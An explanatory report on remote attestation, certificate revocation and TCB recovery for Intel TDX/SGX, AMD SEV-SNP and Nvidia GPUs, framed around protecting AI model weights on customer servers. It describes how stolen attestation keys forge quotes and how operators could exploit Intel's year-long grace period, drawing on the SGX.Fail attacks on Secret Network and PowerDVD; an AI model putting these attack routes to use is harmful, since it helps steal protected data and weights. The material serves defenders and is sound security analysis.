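# Attestation key revocation and TCB recovery after trusted-hardware vulnerabilities

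## How a chip proves what it is running

Remote attestation lets someone check which hardware and software a distant computer is running before trusting it with a secret. Intel and AMD build support for it into their server processors, and Nvidia into its data-centre GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. The check relies on a private key inside the chip and on certificates that the chip's vendor has issued for that key. If researchers find a flaw in the chip's firmware, or somebody extracts the key, a valid certificate is no longer good evidence that the machine is safe. The vendor can then revoke the certificate by announcing that it should no longer be trusted. The vendor can also repair the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, microcode and firmware that must be sound for the chip's protection to hold. TCB recovery means making such a repair and giving outsiders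 a way to check that a given machine has it.

AI developers can use attestation to protect models that run on other people's servers. Suppose a hospital wants to run a developer's model on a server in its own building, so that patient records never leave. The developer does not want the hospital, or anyone who breaks into it, to copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. So the developer ships the weights encrypted and releases the decryption key only if the server's attestation report passes. The hardware produces and signs this report, which identifies the chip, firmware and software that are running.

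*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a vendor-neutral framework the Internet Engineering Task Force issued in 2023, lists almost exactly this arrangement among its reference cases, with the customer as a possible attacker. Nvidia publishes a design for it, aimed at frontier model vendors who want to deploy inside customers' own environments. Google's Gemini is a commercial example. According to Nvidia, customers with strict data rules can run Gemini in their own data centres on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, whose confidential computing features protect it.

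### The protected part of the machine

Encryption protects model weights on disk and in transit, but the processor normally has to decrypt them to use them. Techniques for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) calls them too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. On an ordinary server, anyone who administers the operating system could therefore read the decrypted weights from memory.

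A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's owner and operating system. The TEEs most relevant here protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains the AMD version. The memory controller encrypts what the virtual machine writes to memory, using a key that the hypervisor (the host software that runs virtual machines) never holds. Other hardware checks detect a hypervisor that swaps memory pages or replays old ones. The design does not guarantee availability, since whoever controls the power can turn the machine off.

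All of this holds only as long as the TCB is sound. Intel's platform TCB includes the processor hardware, its microcode, the system firmware, the BIOS settings and some platform software. Most of these can change after sale, though not the processor's circuitry or the fuses that hold its cryptographic keys. For a confidential virtual machine under TDX, *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) adds the software that the tenant runs inside it. The paper also points out that Intel publishes source code for several TDX components, but that tenants must still trust Intel to have built the signed version from that code. Asad and colleagues write that an AMD deployment "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one".

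The AMD threat model, as Asad and colleagues describe it, trusts whoever houses the hardware not to probe the memory bus, glitch the power supply or open the chip package. This assumption fits the hospital's server badly, because the hardware is housed not by a cloud company but by the customer, from whom the developer is hiding the weights. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, written for such deployments, also puts physical attacks out of scope. Birkholz and colleagues remark that a verifier may have good reason to trust devices on its own premises and distrust devices that belong to others. The gap is serious for models with dangerous capabilities, since a RAND report cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic calls for TEEs with protection against physical attacks at its two highest security levels.

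### What goes into a report

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of what the chip loaded, a short value that changes if any of the input changes. On AMD's chips a separate security processor computes it while it builds the virtual machine, one memory page at a time. If D is the running value, each page updates it roughly like this:

D(new) = SHA-384( D(old), SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions )

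Because each step includes the previous result, loading the same pages in a different order or changing one byte gives a different final value. In a typical launch, the measurement covers the virtual machine's boot firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's command line, but not files the machine reads later. The developer has to compute the expected value in advance, which requires a build process that produces identical bytes every time. Even a stray timestamp will prevent a match. A match shows only that the loaded image is the one the developer approved, so an approved image containing a backdoor will also match.

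The vendor's firmware changes with every security update, and a newer version should normally pass, so its version is compared less strictly. The vendor gives each component a security version number (SVN), a counter that it raises when the component receives a security fix. The developer can then require a particular measurement but only a minimum SVN. On two generations of AMD server chips, Milan and Genoa, the attestation report packs the versions of four components into a single 64-bit value.

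A signature on these contents means little unless the reader knows whose key made it, which the certificate chain establishes. The vendor keeps a root key under heavy protection and uses it to sign an intermediate key, often one per product family. The intermediate key signs a certificate for a key belonging to one chip or machine. AMD's chip key, the VCEK, signs reports directly, while Intel's equivalent, the PCK, certifies another key that signs them. These three private keys are called attestation keys. Anyone who already has a trustworthy copy of the vendor's root certificate can follow the chain down to the report. Asad and colleagues advise building that copy into the checking software, because if the software downloads the root certificate during the check, an attacker on the network could replace it with a false one.

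### From challenge to key

The verifier is the software or service that does the checking. The relying party is whoever acts on the result. Here that is the developer, who acts through a key service that holds the key to the weights. The sequence below combines the key-release design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic with the checks that Asad and colleagues set out for AMD. The order varies between real systems.

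1. The operator starts the confidential virtual machine, and the chip measures it as it loads. The weights on the disk are still encrypted.
2. The virtual machine generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and contacts the key service. The service sends back a nonce, a random number that it has not used before.
3. The virtual machine asks the chip for an attestation report and passes along a hash of the nonce and its public key. The chip puts that hash into the report beside the measurement and the version numbers, then signs the whole.
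4. The report travels to the verifier. The operator's network carries it, and any change on the way would break the signature.
5. The verifier gathers its collateral, which is the certificates, revocation lists and version tables it needs. It follows the certificate chain from the root, looks for each certificate on the vendor's certificate revocation list (CRL), and checks the report's signature.
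6. The verifier compares the contents with the developer's policy. The measurement must match, debugging must be off, the SVNs must reach the minimum, and the hash must fit the nonce and the public key.
7. If everything passes, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. Only that virtual machine has the private half, so only it can unwrap the key and decrypt the weights, inside protected memory.

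The nonce prevents the operator from replaying a report that the machine produced before somebody tampered with it. Including the public key prevents the operator from using a genuine report from a sound machine to have the key sent to an unsound one.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system of this kind for machines owned by unknown providers. Its key service releases a separate disk key for each virtual machine once the TDX measurements match the recorded values. If a provider has altered the kernel, the firmware or anything else in the measured boot chain, the launch halts and the disk stays encrypted.

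### Why the GPU needs its own report

A large model runs mostly on GPUs, which have their own memory and firmware and usually come from a different manufacturer than the CPU. Intel's signature on a report about the processor is therefore not evidence about the GPU, even though the model's weights pass through both. In their paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a two-TEE design in which the protected program on the CPU decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the GPU and sends them across, and the GPU decrypts them inside its own TEE. A flaw in either TEE exposes the weights. They also consider a design in which only the GPU holds the key, so the CPU forwards data it cannot read, and another in which an ordinary GPU without a TEE is attached to the protected CPU environment. They warn that the last design is not airtight.

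The two reports come from unrelated chains of keys. *EnclaveX* (2026), which presents a system that joins CPU and GPU protection, describes both chains. A key certified by the PCK signs the Intel report. An Nvidia Hopper GPU creates an attestation key at boot and signs its public half with an identity key embedded in the hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the combined check on newer equipment. The relying party examines a TDX quote (Intel's term for an attestation report) together with an Nvidia report, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the chain validates. Intel has worked with Nvidia on a single attestation service for both chips, acknowledging that customers would otherwise have to deal with two.

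Birkholz and colleagues call equipment a composite device if its trustworthiness depends on all its parts. The developer therefore has to check two vendors' revocation lists and two sets of minimum versions, and a failure for either vendor is enough to withhold the key. In the decentralised system, a node must pass the TDX check to get the disk key and a separate Nvidia check to receive work. A developer whose weights were on that disk would want the node to pass both checks before it gets the key.

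### Who controls what

Nvidia divides responsibility for a customer-run deployment among seven parties. The table regroups them by their role in revocation and adds the chip vendor. For the hospital, the customer and the operator would often be the same organisation.

| Party | What it controls | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip vendor | Root keys, signed firmware, certificates, revocation lists, version tables | Install an update on somebody else's server |
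| Server maker | Host firmware for its own models | Issue or revoke a chip's certificate |
| Operator | Power, network, installation of updates, launch of the virtual machine | Read the weights, as long as the TEE holds |
| Verifier | Which collateral it fetches and how it applies the policy | Recognise a forgery made with a genuine stolen key that nobody has revoked |
| Developer | Encrypted weights, expected measurements, minimum versions, conditions for key release | Repair the chip |
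| Customer | Its own data, who may use the model, what the system logs | Read the weights, as long as the TEE holds |

The chip vendor may run the verifier, as Intel does with Intel Trust Authority, or the developer may run its own. Whoever runs it needs to be monitored, since Nvidia lists a compromised attestation or key-release administrator among the threats its design does not cover.

### Revoking, refusing and stopping

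People often use "revocation" loosely, for three acts that different parties carry out and that have different effects.

The vendor revokes a machine's certificate by adding it to a certificate revocation list (CRL). A verifier with the current list rejects every report that depends on that certificate, whatever firmware the machine runs. A verifier that never fetches the list keeps accepting them. Birkholz and colleagues make the verifier and the relying party responsible for checking for revocation.

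*Refusing an outdated firmware version* is a policy decision. The certificate may be valid and the report genuine, but the SVN is too low. The vendor publishes which version counts as current, and the relying party decides whether to require it. Intel's verification service labels such a machine "OutOfDate", but Intel says relying parties may need to accept that label for a limited time because cloud companies cannot patch a whole fleet on the day a fix appears. The operator can end the refusal by installing the update, which would not work if the certificate had been revoked.

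Neither of these *stops a workload that is already running*. Attestation happens at one moment, and once the virtual machine has the key, the weights sit decrypted in its memory. Adding an entry to a revocation list does not remove them. The operator can switch the machine off, but an operator who wants to keep the model has no reason to. The developer can plan ahead by building the software so that it must attest again at intervals to renew its key. Birkholz and colleagues say that a relying party must not allow use to continue past the period for which it considers a result fresh. They also concede that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces a report, so shorter intervals reduce the risk but do not eliminate it.

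### Flaws that firmware can close, and secrets that have left the chip

Suppose researchers find a firmware bug that lets the hypervisor read a confidential virtual machine's memory. The vendor fixes the bug and raises the SVN, the operator installs the new firmware, and the developer raises the minimum SVN it accepts. If the bug exposed no secrets that the machine still relies on after the update, the machine is as trustworthy as it was thought to be before the bug was found. But an operator who exploited the bug before the update may still have a copy of the weights.

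Someone who steals an attestation key can write a report on any computer, with the measurement the developer expects, the developer's own nonce and the latest version number, and sign it correctly. The forged report contains the thief's public key, so the key service encrypts the weights' key for the thief. Raising the minimum SVN doesn't help by itself if the thief can also sign for the new version. The verifier has to stop accepting the stolen key, either because the vendor has revoked its certificate or because a replacement has made it obsolete.

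Whether a compromised key can be replaced depends on which secret leaked. AMD's chips derive the VCEK from a secret seed in the chip and the firmware version, using a function that is impractical to reverse. Someone who steals the key for one version therefore cannot work out the key for the next, and after an update, verifiers can refuse the stolen key because it belongs to old firmware. But anyone who has the seed can compute the key for every version. Asad and colleagues report that researchers extracted the seed from Milan processors using only software, by exploiting a chain of firmware flaws, and could then forge reports for any firmware version. The flaw that gave them initial access has since been patched, which makes it harder to extract more seeds but doesn't protect chips whose seeds were already copied.

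A single bug can therefore cause both kinds of failure, and a physical attack can extract a key without any firmware bug. If the exposed secret is in the fuses, the vendor cannot replace it in chips it has already sold and can only revoke the certificates that depend on it.

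## How Intel replaces certificates after a fix

When a machine receives a firmware fix from Intel, it also gets a new signing key that its old firmware could not have computed. Intel certifies that key together with the new version numbers. Intel built most of this system for SGX, a TEE that predates TDX and protects a single program, called an enclave, instead of a whole virtual machine. TDX still relies on SGX enclaves to produce a quote.

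### From the fuses to the quote

Each processor contains a Root Provisioning Key, a secret unique to that chip. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, the documentation for a platform that uses SGX, explains that Intel keeps a copy of every key to support attestation. Servers also need to be registered with Intel because they can hold several processors, which negotiate a set of shared platform keys. The BIOS stores these keys in encrypted form in a file called the platform manifest, and only Intel's registration service can decrypt them. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for companies that operate TDX machines, requires registration even for a server with one processor.

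An enclave called the Provisioning Certification Enclave (PCE) derives the machine's PCK. It runs a processor instruction, EGETKEY, that computes a key from the hardware secret and the versions in use:

PCK = derive( hardware root key, SVNs of the machine's components, SVN of the PCE )

Enclaive's *DCAP attestation framework* describes the resulting PCK as a 256-bit elliptic-curve signing key unique to the device, its current SVNs and the PCE's own version, so raising any of those SVNs changes the key. The derivation works in only one direction, according to *TEE* (Anati, 2016), a set of Intel slides about an earlier form of SGX attestation. Newer firmware can recompute the keys that older versions used to encrypt stored data, so enclaves can still open their old files. Older firmware cannot compute the keys of newer versions. As with AMD's VCEK, a thief who steals a PCK therefore cannot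 derive its successor without the root key.

According to the documentation for Intel's certificate service, Intel derives the public half of each PCK from the platform keys it received at registration, so the machine does not need to send the new public key. Intel can therefore issue a certificate for every combination of versions it recognises. An operator can request all of these certificates or only the one that best fits the machine's patch level. Operators who don't want Intel to store their platform keys can register indirectly. Intel then discards the keys as soon as it has derived the PCK, and the operator has to supply the manifest again to get later certificates.

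The PCE uses the PCK to certify the key of a quoting enclave, which signs the quotes. The full chain is:

Intel root key → Intel intermediate key → PCK → quoting enclave's attestation key → quote

TDX needs the quoting enclave because a confidential virtual machine cannot produce a quote by itself. When the virtual machine requests a report, the processor protects the report with an HMAC, a kind of checksum that nobody can make or check without a secret key. Cheng and colleagues explain that only the processor has this key, so an enclave on the same machine can check the report but a developer elsewhere cannot. A program on the machine therefore has to sign the report so that outsiders can verify it. That program needs protection from the operator, who could otherwise copy its signing key.

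SGX already had a quoting enclave, and Intel extended the SGX attestation process to cover TDX. The TDX version runs on the host or in a separate virtual machine, and checks that the report came from the same machine before signing it. Operators therefore have to keep SGX enabled on a TDX server, even if none of their customers use it, and a flaw in SGX can make TDX quotes untrustworthy. Intel would have to replace this arrangement before it could retire SGX on these machines.

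### How a verifier judges the version numbers

A valid signature shows that a quote came from a genuine Intel machine, but the verifier must also check whether the firmware is current. For each type of platform, Intel publishes a signed file called TCB Info, which contains a sorted list of TCB levels. Each level is a set of minimum SVNs with a status attached. It has 16 slots for SGX components such as microcode and startup code, one number for the PCE, and, in the TDX edition, another 16 slots. Intel leaves some slots at zero. The file also has a sequence number that rises with each recovery, and Intel uses the same number to name the recovery, as in TCB-R 20.

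Intel specifies the matching rule as follows.

1. The verifier reads the platform type, the 16 SGX component SVNs and the PCE's SVN from the machine's PCK certificate.
2. It opens the TCB Info for that platform type and starts with the level at the top.
3. It compares the SVNs one at a time. For TDX it also compares the SVNs inside the report.
4. If every SVN equals or exceeds the level's minimum, the verifier takes that level's status and stops. Otherwise it moves down to the next level.
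5. If the machine meets no level at all, its TCB level is unsupported.

The example below uses invented numbers and only three components: microcode, the loader that starts the TDX module (the firmware that manages confidential virtual machines), and the PCE.

| Level | Microcode | Loader | PCE | Status before the recovery | Status after the recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 11 | Not in the table yet | UpToDate |
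| B | 4 | 2 | 11 | UpToDate | OutOfDate |
| C | 3 | 2 | 11 | OutOfDate | OutOfDate |

The hospital's server has microcode SVN 4, loader SVN 2 and PCE SVN 11. Before the recovery, it meets level B, the top of the list, and counts as UpToDate. Intel then fixes a flaw in the loader, raises the loader's SVN to 3 and adds level A. Nothing on the server has changed, but its loader's SVN is too low for level A, so the verifier moves down to level B, which is now marked OutOfDate. After the hospital installs the new loader and fetches a new certificate, the server meets level A.

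A high number for one component does not make up for a low number for another. A server with the new loader but older microcode (3, 3, 11) fails levels A and B because of its microcode and gets level C.

Most of the SVNs come from the PCK certificate, so a patched server keeps its old status until the operator fetches the new certificate. Fetching the certificate for level A without installing the fix would not work, because that certificate belongs to a different PCK. The unpatched machine cannot derive that PCK, so the chain of signatures would not verify.

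On a TDX machine, the TDX module and the quoting enclave each get their own check. For newer generations of the module, TCB Info includes a separate list of levels, which the verifier compares with the module version in the report. The quoting enclave has its own signed identity file, which gives the enclave's signer and product number and lists the status of each version. A machine with current microcode can therefore still have an outdated module or quoting enclave.

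### The seven statuses

Intel gives each platform level one of seven statuses. The module and the quoting enclave can only be UpToDate, OutOfDate or Revoked.

| Status | Meaning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | The machine has every fix that attestation currently enforces | None needed |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The firmware is current, but the protected software may need its own defence against a known flaw | The developer changes its software |
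| ConfigurationNeeded | The firmware is current, but the platform may need different settings | The operator changes the settings |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of these conditions apply | Both parties act |
| OutOfDate | The machine lacks at least one enforced fix | The operator installs the update |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The machine lacks a fix and may also need different settings | The operator does both |
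| Revoked | Intel considers a machine at this level untrustworthy | The relying party should refuse it |

In a sample policy for its own verification service, Intel accepts UpToDate and the three statuses that indicate only a possible need for software hardening or configuration changes. A model developer may want to distinguish among those three. SWHardeningNeeded concerns software that the developer wrote and whose measurement it already checks, so the developer can find out for itself whether the software includes the defence. ConfigurationNeeded concerns settings that the operator controls. It means only that a change may be necessary, so it is not evidence that the operator has made one. If the developer is hiding the weights from the operator, it needs other evidence of the change.

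When a TCB level is Revoked, that status applies to every machine at that level. Under the matching rule, a machine that reaches a higher level takes on that level's status. For stolen keys, Intel instead uses its certificate revocation list, where each entry applies to a particular PCK certificate.

A platform can be rated UpToDate and still lack a fix that Intel has published, because the status covers only enforced fixes. Intel calls a fix enforced when attestation can detect it and gives a different result if it is missing. Intel's table may not require a published fix yet, and the date of enforcement also depends on whether the verifier requests the "early" or the "standard" edition of the table.

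TCB Info can list the security advisories behind a status, so a relying party can judge a machine by its specific flaws. Intel suggests, for instance, that a relying party might accept an outdated machine that lacks only fixes for very minor issues. This requires a complete list, which Intel's verification library did not always return. During TCB-R 20, Intel warned that the library could omit three advisories about the TDX module, an error it had first identified in TCB-R 18. The statuses remained accurate, but a developer who checked only for particular advisories, and not the status, could have accepted a machine with one of those flaws. Intel fixed the library in late 2025.

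### The steps of a recovery

Intel aims for two TCB recoveries a year. It carried out five between February 2024 and February 2026. A recovery that involves the BIOS goes through all of these steps:

1. Intel publishes a security advisory, generally once a fix is available. On 11 August 2026, for example, Intel (2026) disclosed a flaw in Xeon 6 processors that could expose data and said that it was planning a TCB recovery.
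2. Intel releases the repaired component. It posts microcode in a public GitHub repository.
3. The server maker builds the component into a new BIOS for its own models. Supermicro's *Intel Platform Update (IPU) Update 2026.1 February 2026* (2026) is a notice of this kind, with a list of the Intel advisories that affect the company's BIOS.
4. The operator installs the update and restarts the server, unless the component is one that it can replace while the server runs.
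5. The operator registers the server with Intel again. The BIOS produces a new platform manifest, and an agent on the host can send it automatically at startup. If the server has no internet access, the operator can copy the manifest to another computer and send it from there.
6. The operator fetches a new PCK certificate. Intel's terms do not allow production systems to request collateral each time they need it, so the operator stores the certificate in a local cache.
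7. The verifier fetches the new TCB Info, the quoting enclave's identity file and the revocation lists. They currently expire 30 days after download.

Intel usually issues the new certificates and the early edition of the new tables on the day of public disclosure, so the operator and the verifier don't have to wait for each other.

If the operator installs the fix but doesn't register the server again, Intel's service may answer the request for a new certificate with a "not found" error. If the operator registers the server but keeps the old certificate, the server still counts as outdated. Either mistake locks out a patched server, and the operator will probably notice when the model fails to start. But if the verifier keeps the old tables, it continues to accept servers without the fix. This causes no visible failure, so the developer has to watch for it.

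### Why some fixes need a reboot and others do not

Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* is a table of processors and flaws, with a code in each cell for the work the operator has to do. In the table below, a warm reset restarts the server without cutting the power, while a cold reset cuts it. An authenticated code module (ACM), such as the loader for the TDX module, is a small program signed by Intel that the processor checks before running it.

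| Code | Component with the flaw | Work for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| SGX_E | One of Intel's own SGX enclaves | Update and reload the enclave |
| TDX_M | TDX module | Replace it at run time if the hypervisor supports this, otherwise do a warm reset |
| MCU_OSPL_TDX_TCBR | Microcode, for TDX | Load it from the operating system at run time if the hypervisor supports this, otherwise do a warm reset |
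| MCU_OSPL_SGX_TCBR | Microcode, for SGX | Load it from the operating system, close all enclaves and run EUPDATESVN, otherwise do a warm reset |
| MCU_BIOS_TCBR | Microcode that has to come from the BIOS chip | Install a new BIOS and restart |
| ACM_SINIT | ACM for Intel's Trusted Execution Technology | Update it at run time, which ends all virtual machines, then do a cold reset so that attestation reflects it |
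| ACM_BIOS | ACM that is part of the BIOS | Install a new BIOS and do a cold reset |

For the two microcode codes that allow loading from the operating system, Intel falls back on a new BIOS if neither route is possible.

Fixing a vulnerability and proving the fix through attestation can take separate steps. An operating system can load new microcode into a running processor and the fix takes effect, but attestation continues to reflect the old version. The EUPDATESVN instruction updates the security version number (SVN) without a restart. All enclaves have to close first, including the Provisioning Certification Enclave (PCE) and the quoting enclave, so the server briefly can't produce quotes. When an authenticated code module (ACM) is part of the BIOS, the operator has to wait for the server maker to release a BIOS update and then shut down everything on the machine, including the model.

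A restart lets the developer's key service apply its new minimum versions, because the virtual machine loses the decrypted weights and has to attest again to get the key. A runtime update does not force it to attest again.

Intel has itself mistaken a runtime fix for a BIOS fix. In TCB-R 19, from May 2025, certain older processors needed only new microcode loaded from the operating system to defend against the Indirect Target Selection flaw. But under the early edition of Intel's tables, those machines needed a new BIOS to get the best status. In the Intel forum notice *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Scott_R_Intel called this "over-enforcing" and announced a correction for 8 August, almost three months after the recovery began. After the correction, operators still had to fetch new PCK certificates, and anyone with a cache had to refresh it. A status can therefore be wrong because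 of a clerical error at Intel, and neither the operator nor the developer can correct the signed table.

#### TCB-R 20, August 2025

TCB-R 20 began on 12 August 2025 and covered six advisories. The required updates depended on the processor. Third-generation Xeon servers, which have SGX but not TDX, needed none. On fifth-generation Xeons, Intel required a new TDX module for three of the advisories and microcode from a new BIOS for another.

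The newer Xeon 6 processors with performance cores needed three kinds of repair. Two advisories required microcode loaded from the BIOS. One of these covered an out-of-bounds write, which Intel told customers to fix with firmware from their system manufacturer. Another advisory required a new TDX module. The remaining flaw, which Intel calls "Memory Overlap" and rates as high severity (7.9 out of 10), could be fixed with a runtime microcode update.

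A machine meets a level only if all its components do, so it becomes UpToDate only when the last repair is in place. An operator of one of these Xeon 6 servers could fix the memory flaw at once, but the server would still count as outdated until the new BIOS was installed. Until then, a developer looking only at the status could not tell this operator from one who had done nothing.

#### TCB-R 21, February 2026

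Every flaw in TCB-R 21, which began on 10 February 2026, was in the TDX module. Intel (2026) rated the main advisory high severity. Some of the flaws came out of a five-month joint review with Google in 2025, and SecurityWeek's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026) reported that one of them could lead to full compromise. According to Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature* (2026), Google's engineers read the code by hand and used their own bug-finding tools and AI models, including Gemini. They examined the features for moving a confidential virtual machine between servers while it runs and for running virtual machines inside one another. They found five vulnerabilities and another 35 weaknesses or possible improvements. Google's *Intel TDX 1.5 full report* concludes that confidential computing needs repeated refinement and other security controls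 around it.

These flaws were serious, but the fix was fairly simple to apply. Intel required module version 1.5.24 on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and 2.0.14 on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. Operators could replace the module without a restart if the hypervisor supported it, and otherwise a warm reset was enough. Intel doesn't ask operators to register again when only the module has changed. The verifier reads the module's version from the report, so it can detect the new version without a new PCK certificate. Some operators may still have waited for their server maker, since Supermicro listed one of the two module advisories among those affecting its BIOS.

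Six months later, on 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed three more vulnerabilities, again with a high overall rating, in module versions up to 1.5.28 and 2.0.16. These included the versions that TCB-R 21 required, so a server running them was vulnerable even though the TCB-R 21 tables would still mark it UpToDate. A developer does not have to wait for Intel's next table, because the attestation report also contains a measurement of the TDX module. The developer can add the repaired module's measurement to its own policy and withhold the weights from any server that runs an older module.

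## How long an outdated Intel machine keeps passing

Intel signs multiple editions of its TCB Info tables that are valid at the same time. When Intel begins a recovery, the "early" edition requires the new fixes from the day of disclosure, while the "standard" edition requires them twelve months later. A verifier that does not specify an edition receives the standard one, so by default a server without the fixes keeps its UpToDate status for a year after the flaws become public.

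### The two editions and their dates

Intel publishes both dates for each recovery, and an older version of the same Intel page gives those for TCB-R 18.

| Recovery | Early edition requires the fixes from | Standard edition requires them from |
|---|---|---|
| TCB-R 18 | 12 November 2024 | 12 November 2025 |
| TCB-R 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| TCB-R 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| TCB-R 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

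Intel announced in August 2026 that it was planning a further recovery, but gave no number or date for it. In its advisory on the TDX module, issued the same day, Intel did not mention a recovery.

In December 2026, a verifier with default settings enforces TCB-R 20 but not TCB-R 21. For fifth-generation Xeon servers, TCB-R 20 required version 1.5.16 of the TDX module, and TCB-R 21 raised the minimum to 1.5.24. A server running 1.5.16 can therefore still pass if its other components are current. That version has counted as outdated under the early edition since February 2026, but will count as current under the standard edition until February 2027.

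The early and standard editions give different results only for unpatched servers, because new firmware also satisfies an old table. Operators can therefore install an update at any time without failing either check. In the earlier example, the hospital's server with the old loader becomes OutOfDate immediately under the early edition but stays UpToDate for another year under the standard one.

### How a few weeks became a year

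Intel first delayed marking machines out of date under EPID, an older attestation system in which machines signed their quotes anonymously and Intel's own service verified them. A software company could not tell whose computers sent the quotes, and often did not control those computers. Intel explained in 2023 that marking the machines out of date on the day of a security update could have cut off many users before they had a chance to install it. Its service therefore gave everyone the same grace period. Software companies disagreed about how long the period should be, and some wanted none, so Intel picked a length that satisfied most of them.

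Intel could delay even that schedule. It had planned to enforce one set of fixes on production systems from 19 July 2022, but withdrew that date after some products developed functional problems. It then aimed to start enforcement no later than 18 April 2023. Intel said the problems did not make the fixes less effective.

TDX uses a newer system, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), which lets relying parties verify quotes themselves and set their own grace periods. Intel still kept a default delay, which was about six to eight weeks in August 2023, though relying parties could then request the new tables on the day of disclosure. According to *Act now* (Beekman, 2025), Intel later kept an outdated table valid for up to six months after the recovery of 12 March 2024, and for twelve months after the next one in November 2024.

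Intel still justifies the delay by warning that an immediate status change could deny service to "a large percentage of a relying party's user base". Scott_R_Intel told customers in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* that the changes were meant to give them more choice and flexibility.

Beekman objects that an infrastructure provider could delay security updates for a year without the workload's owner being able to tell, and that a year is far longer than the industry normally allows for patching. Beekman works for Fortanix, a confidential computing company that uses the same article to advertise its own protection against the problem. But the dates support the objection, and the delay is especially serious for a model developer. Intel designed the grace period for companies whose customers were slow to patch but mostly honest. An operator who wants to steal a model's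 weights can read the advisory, leave the flaw unpatched and still receive the decryption key.

Intel's "over-enforcing" mistake in TCB-R 19 is one argument for the delay, because it affected only verifiers that had requested the early edition or table number 19 specifically. Scott_R_Intel scheduled a correction for August 2025 that covered Ice Lake servers and some Coffee Lake processors, and promised one for the other affected products soon afterwards. The standard edition did not apply TCB-R 19 until May 2026, so Intel had nine months to finish the corrections before most relying parties would have noticed. The affected processors support SGX but not TDX, so the mistake did not affect confidential virtual machines. A similar mistake could affect them, and a developer who uses the early edition needs a way to make exceptions.

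### What slow updates allowed: the SGX.Fail study

The most detailed measurements of how long fixes take to reach machines come from the SGX.Fail study, which van Schaik, Seto and colleagues published as *SoK*. It measured how long BIOS updates took during the EPID period, when an attestation could reflect new microcode only if the microcode came with a BIOS update.

The researchers downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers: ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI. They used software to extract the microcode from each update because the release notes were inconsistent. Of the roughly 173,000 microcode updates they extracted, around 5,300 were the first to fix a known SGX flaw on a particular product. For six flaws disclosed between 2018 and 2020, they counted the days from public disclosure to the first BIOS with the fix.

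HP was the fastest to release fixes, with a median of 25 days, and Lenovo was the slowest, with 125. The median for mid-ranked vendors was 52 days. Some products had a fix before the flaw became public, while others didn't get one for many months.

These figures probably understate the real delay. The researchers assumed that every product that could receive a fix had one by the end of the survey, and they had to trust the manufacturers' upload dates. They also measured when updates became available rather than when owners installed them, and they suspected that many owners never did, though they could not check BIOS versions remotely. For comparison, Microsoft distributed microcode for the same six flaws through Windows on the day of disclosure for two of them, within 50 days for another two, and after 83 days for the rest. Those updates fixed the flaws but, without a new BIOS, could not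 improve a machine's attestation status.

Intel's own schedule added to the delay. On 9 August 2022 it disclosed a flaw that let someone in control of a machine read data from SGX enclaves. Two months later, its attestation service still rated vulnerable machines as fully trusted. Intel had planned the TCB recovery for 7 March 2023. After the researchers reported what they had done in the meantime, Intel moved the date forward to 29 November 2022 for some platforms and to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops.

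#### Secret Network

The researchers had broken the privacy of Secret Network, a blockchain worth about $150 million in October 2022. Ordinary blockchains are public, but Secret encrypted its users' transactions and processed them only inside SGX enclaves. All the enclaves shared one 32-byte secret, the consensus seed, from which they derived the decryption keys. A new computer received the seed after it passed attestation, much as a server in a customer's data centre receives the key to a model's weights.

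Van Schaik and colleagues bought a server with a vulnerable processor and registered it with the network. Intel's service rated the server as trusted, so the network sent it the seed, which they extracted. With the seed, they could decrypt the state of every contract on the network and reconstruct users' balances and transfers, although they limited their tests to their own transactions. They also extracted the server's attestation key, which they believed would let an attacker run a whole node outside SGX.

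Secret had followed Intel's advice and checked the attestation status, but the status was out of date. In response, it stopped registering new machines, worked with Intel to identify and block the vulnerable models, and moved to a new seed, which protected only later transactions. The old seed had been in use since the network launched, and the flaw had been public for months, so the researchers concluded that users should consider everything encrypted with that seed compromised. A developer whose weights leaked during a grace period would be in a similar position.

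#### PowerDVD

The researchers' other target was CyberLink's PowerDVD, at the time the only software licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC. CyberLink's server sent the disc decryption keys to an SGX enclave on the customer's computer. Here Intel's service did report that an unpatched machine was out of date, but CyberLink accepted it anyway. Many of its customers were not technical, and they would have had to install a new BIOS to restore the trusted status.

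Van Schaik and colleagues used Foreshadow, an attack that had been public since 2018, to extract an attestation key from an unpatched processor. They signed a false quote with that key. CyberLink's server could not distinguish the quote from a real one and sent the keys to a program running outside SGX. The researchers then played an unmodified disc on a Linux computer without SGX support. They recommended that CyberLink divide its customers into small groups with separate keys, so that it could revoke a leaked key without affecting every customer.

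#### Whether the evidence justifies a year

Intel shut down the EPID attestation service on 2 April 2025, and two of the study's criticisms no longer apply in the same form. Relying parties can now get new tables on the day of disclosure, and operators can install some microcode updates without a new BIOS. If Secret had been able to use the early edition of the tables in 2022, it could have refused the researchers' server in August. It would also have refused honest operators whose manufacturers had not yet released a new BIOS.

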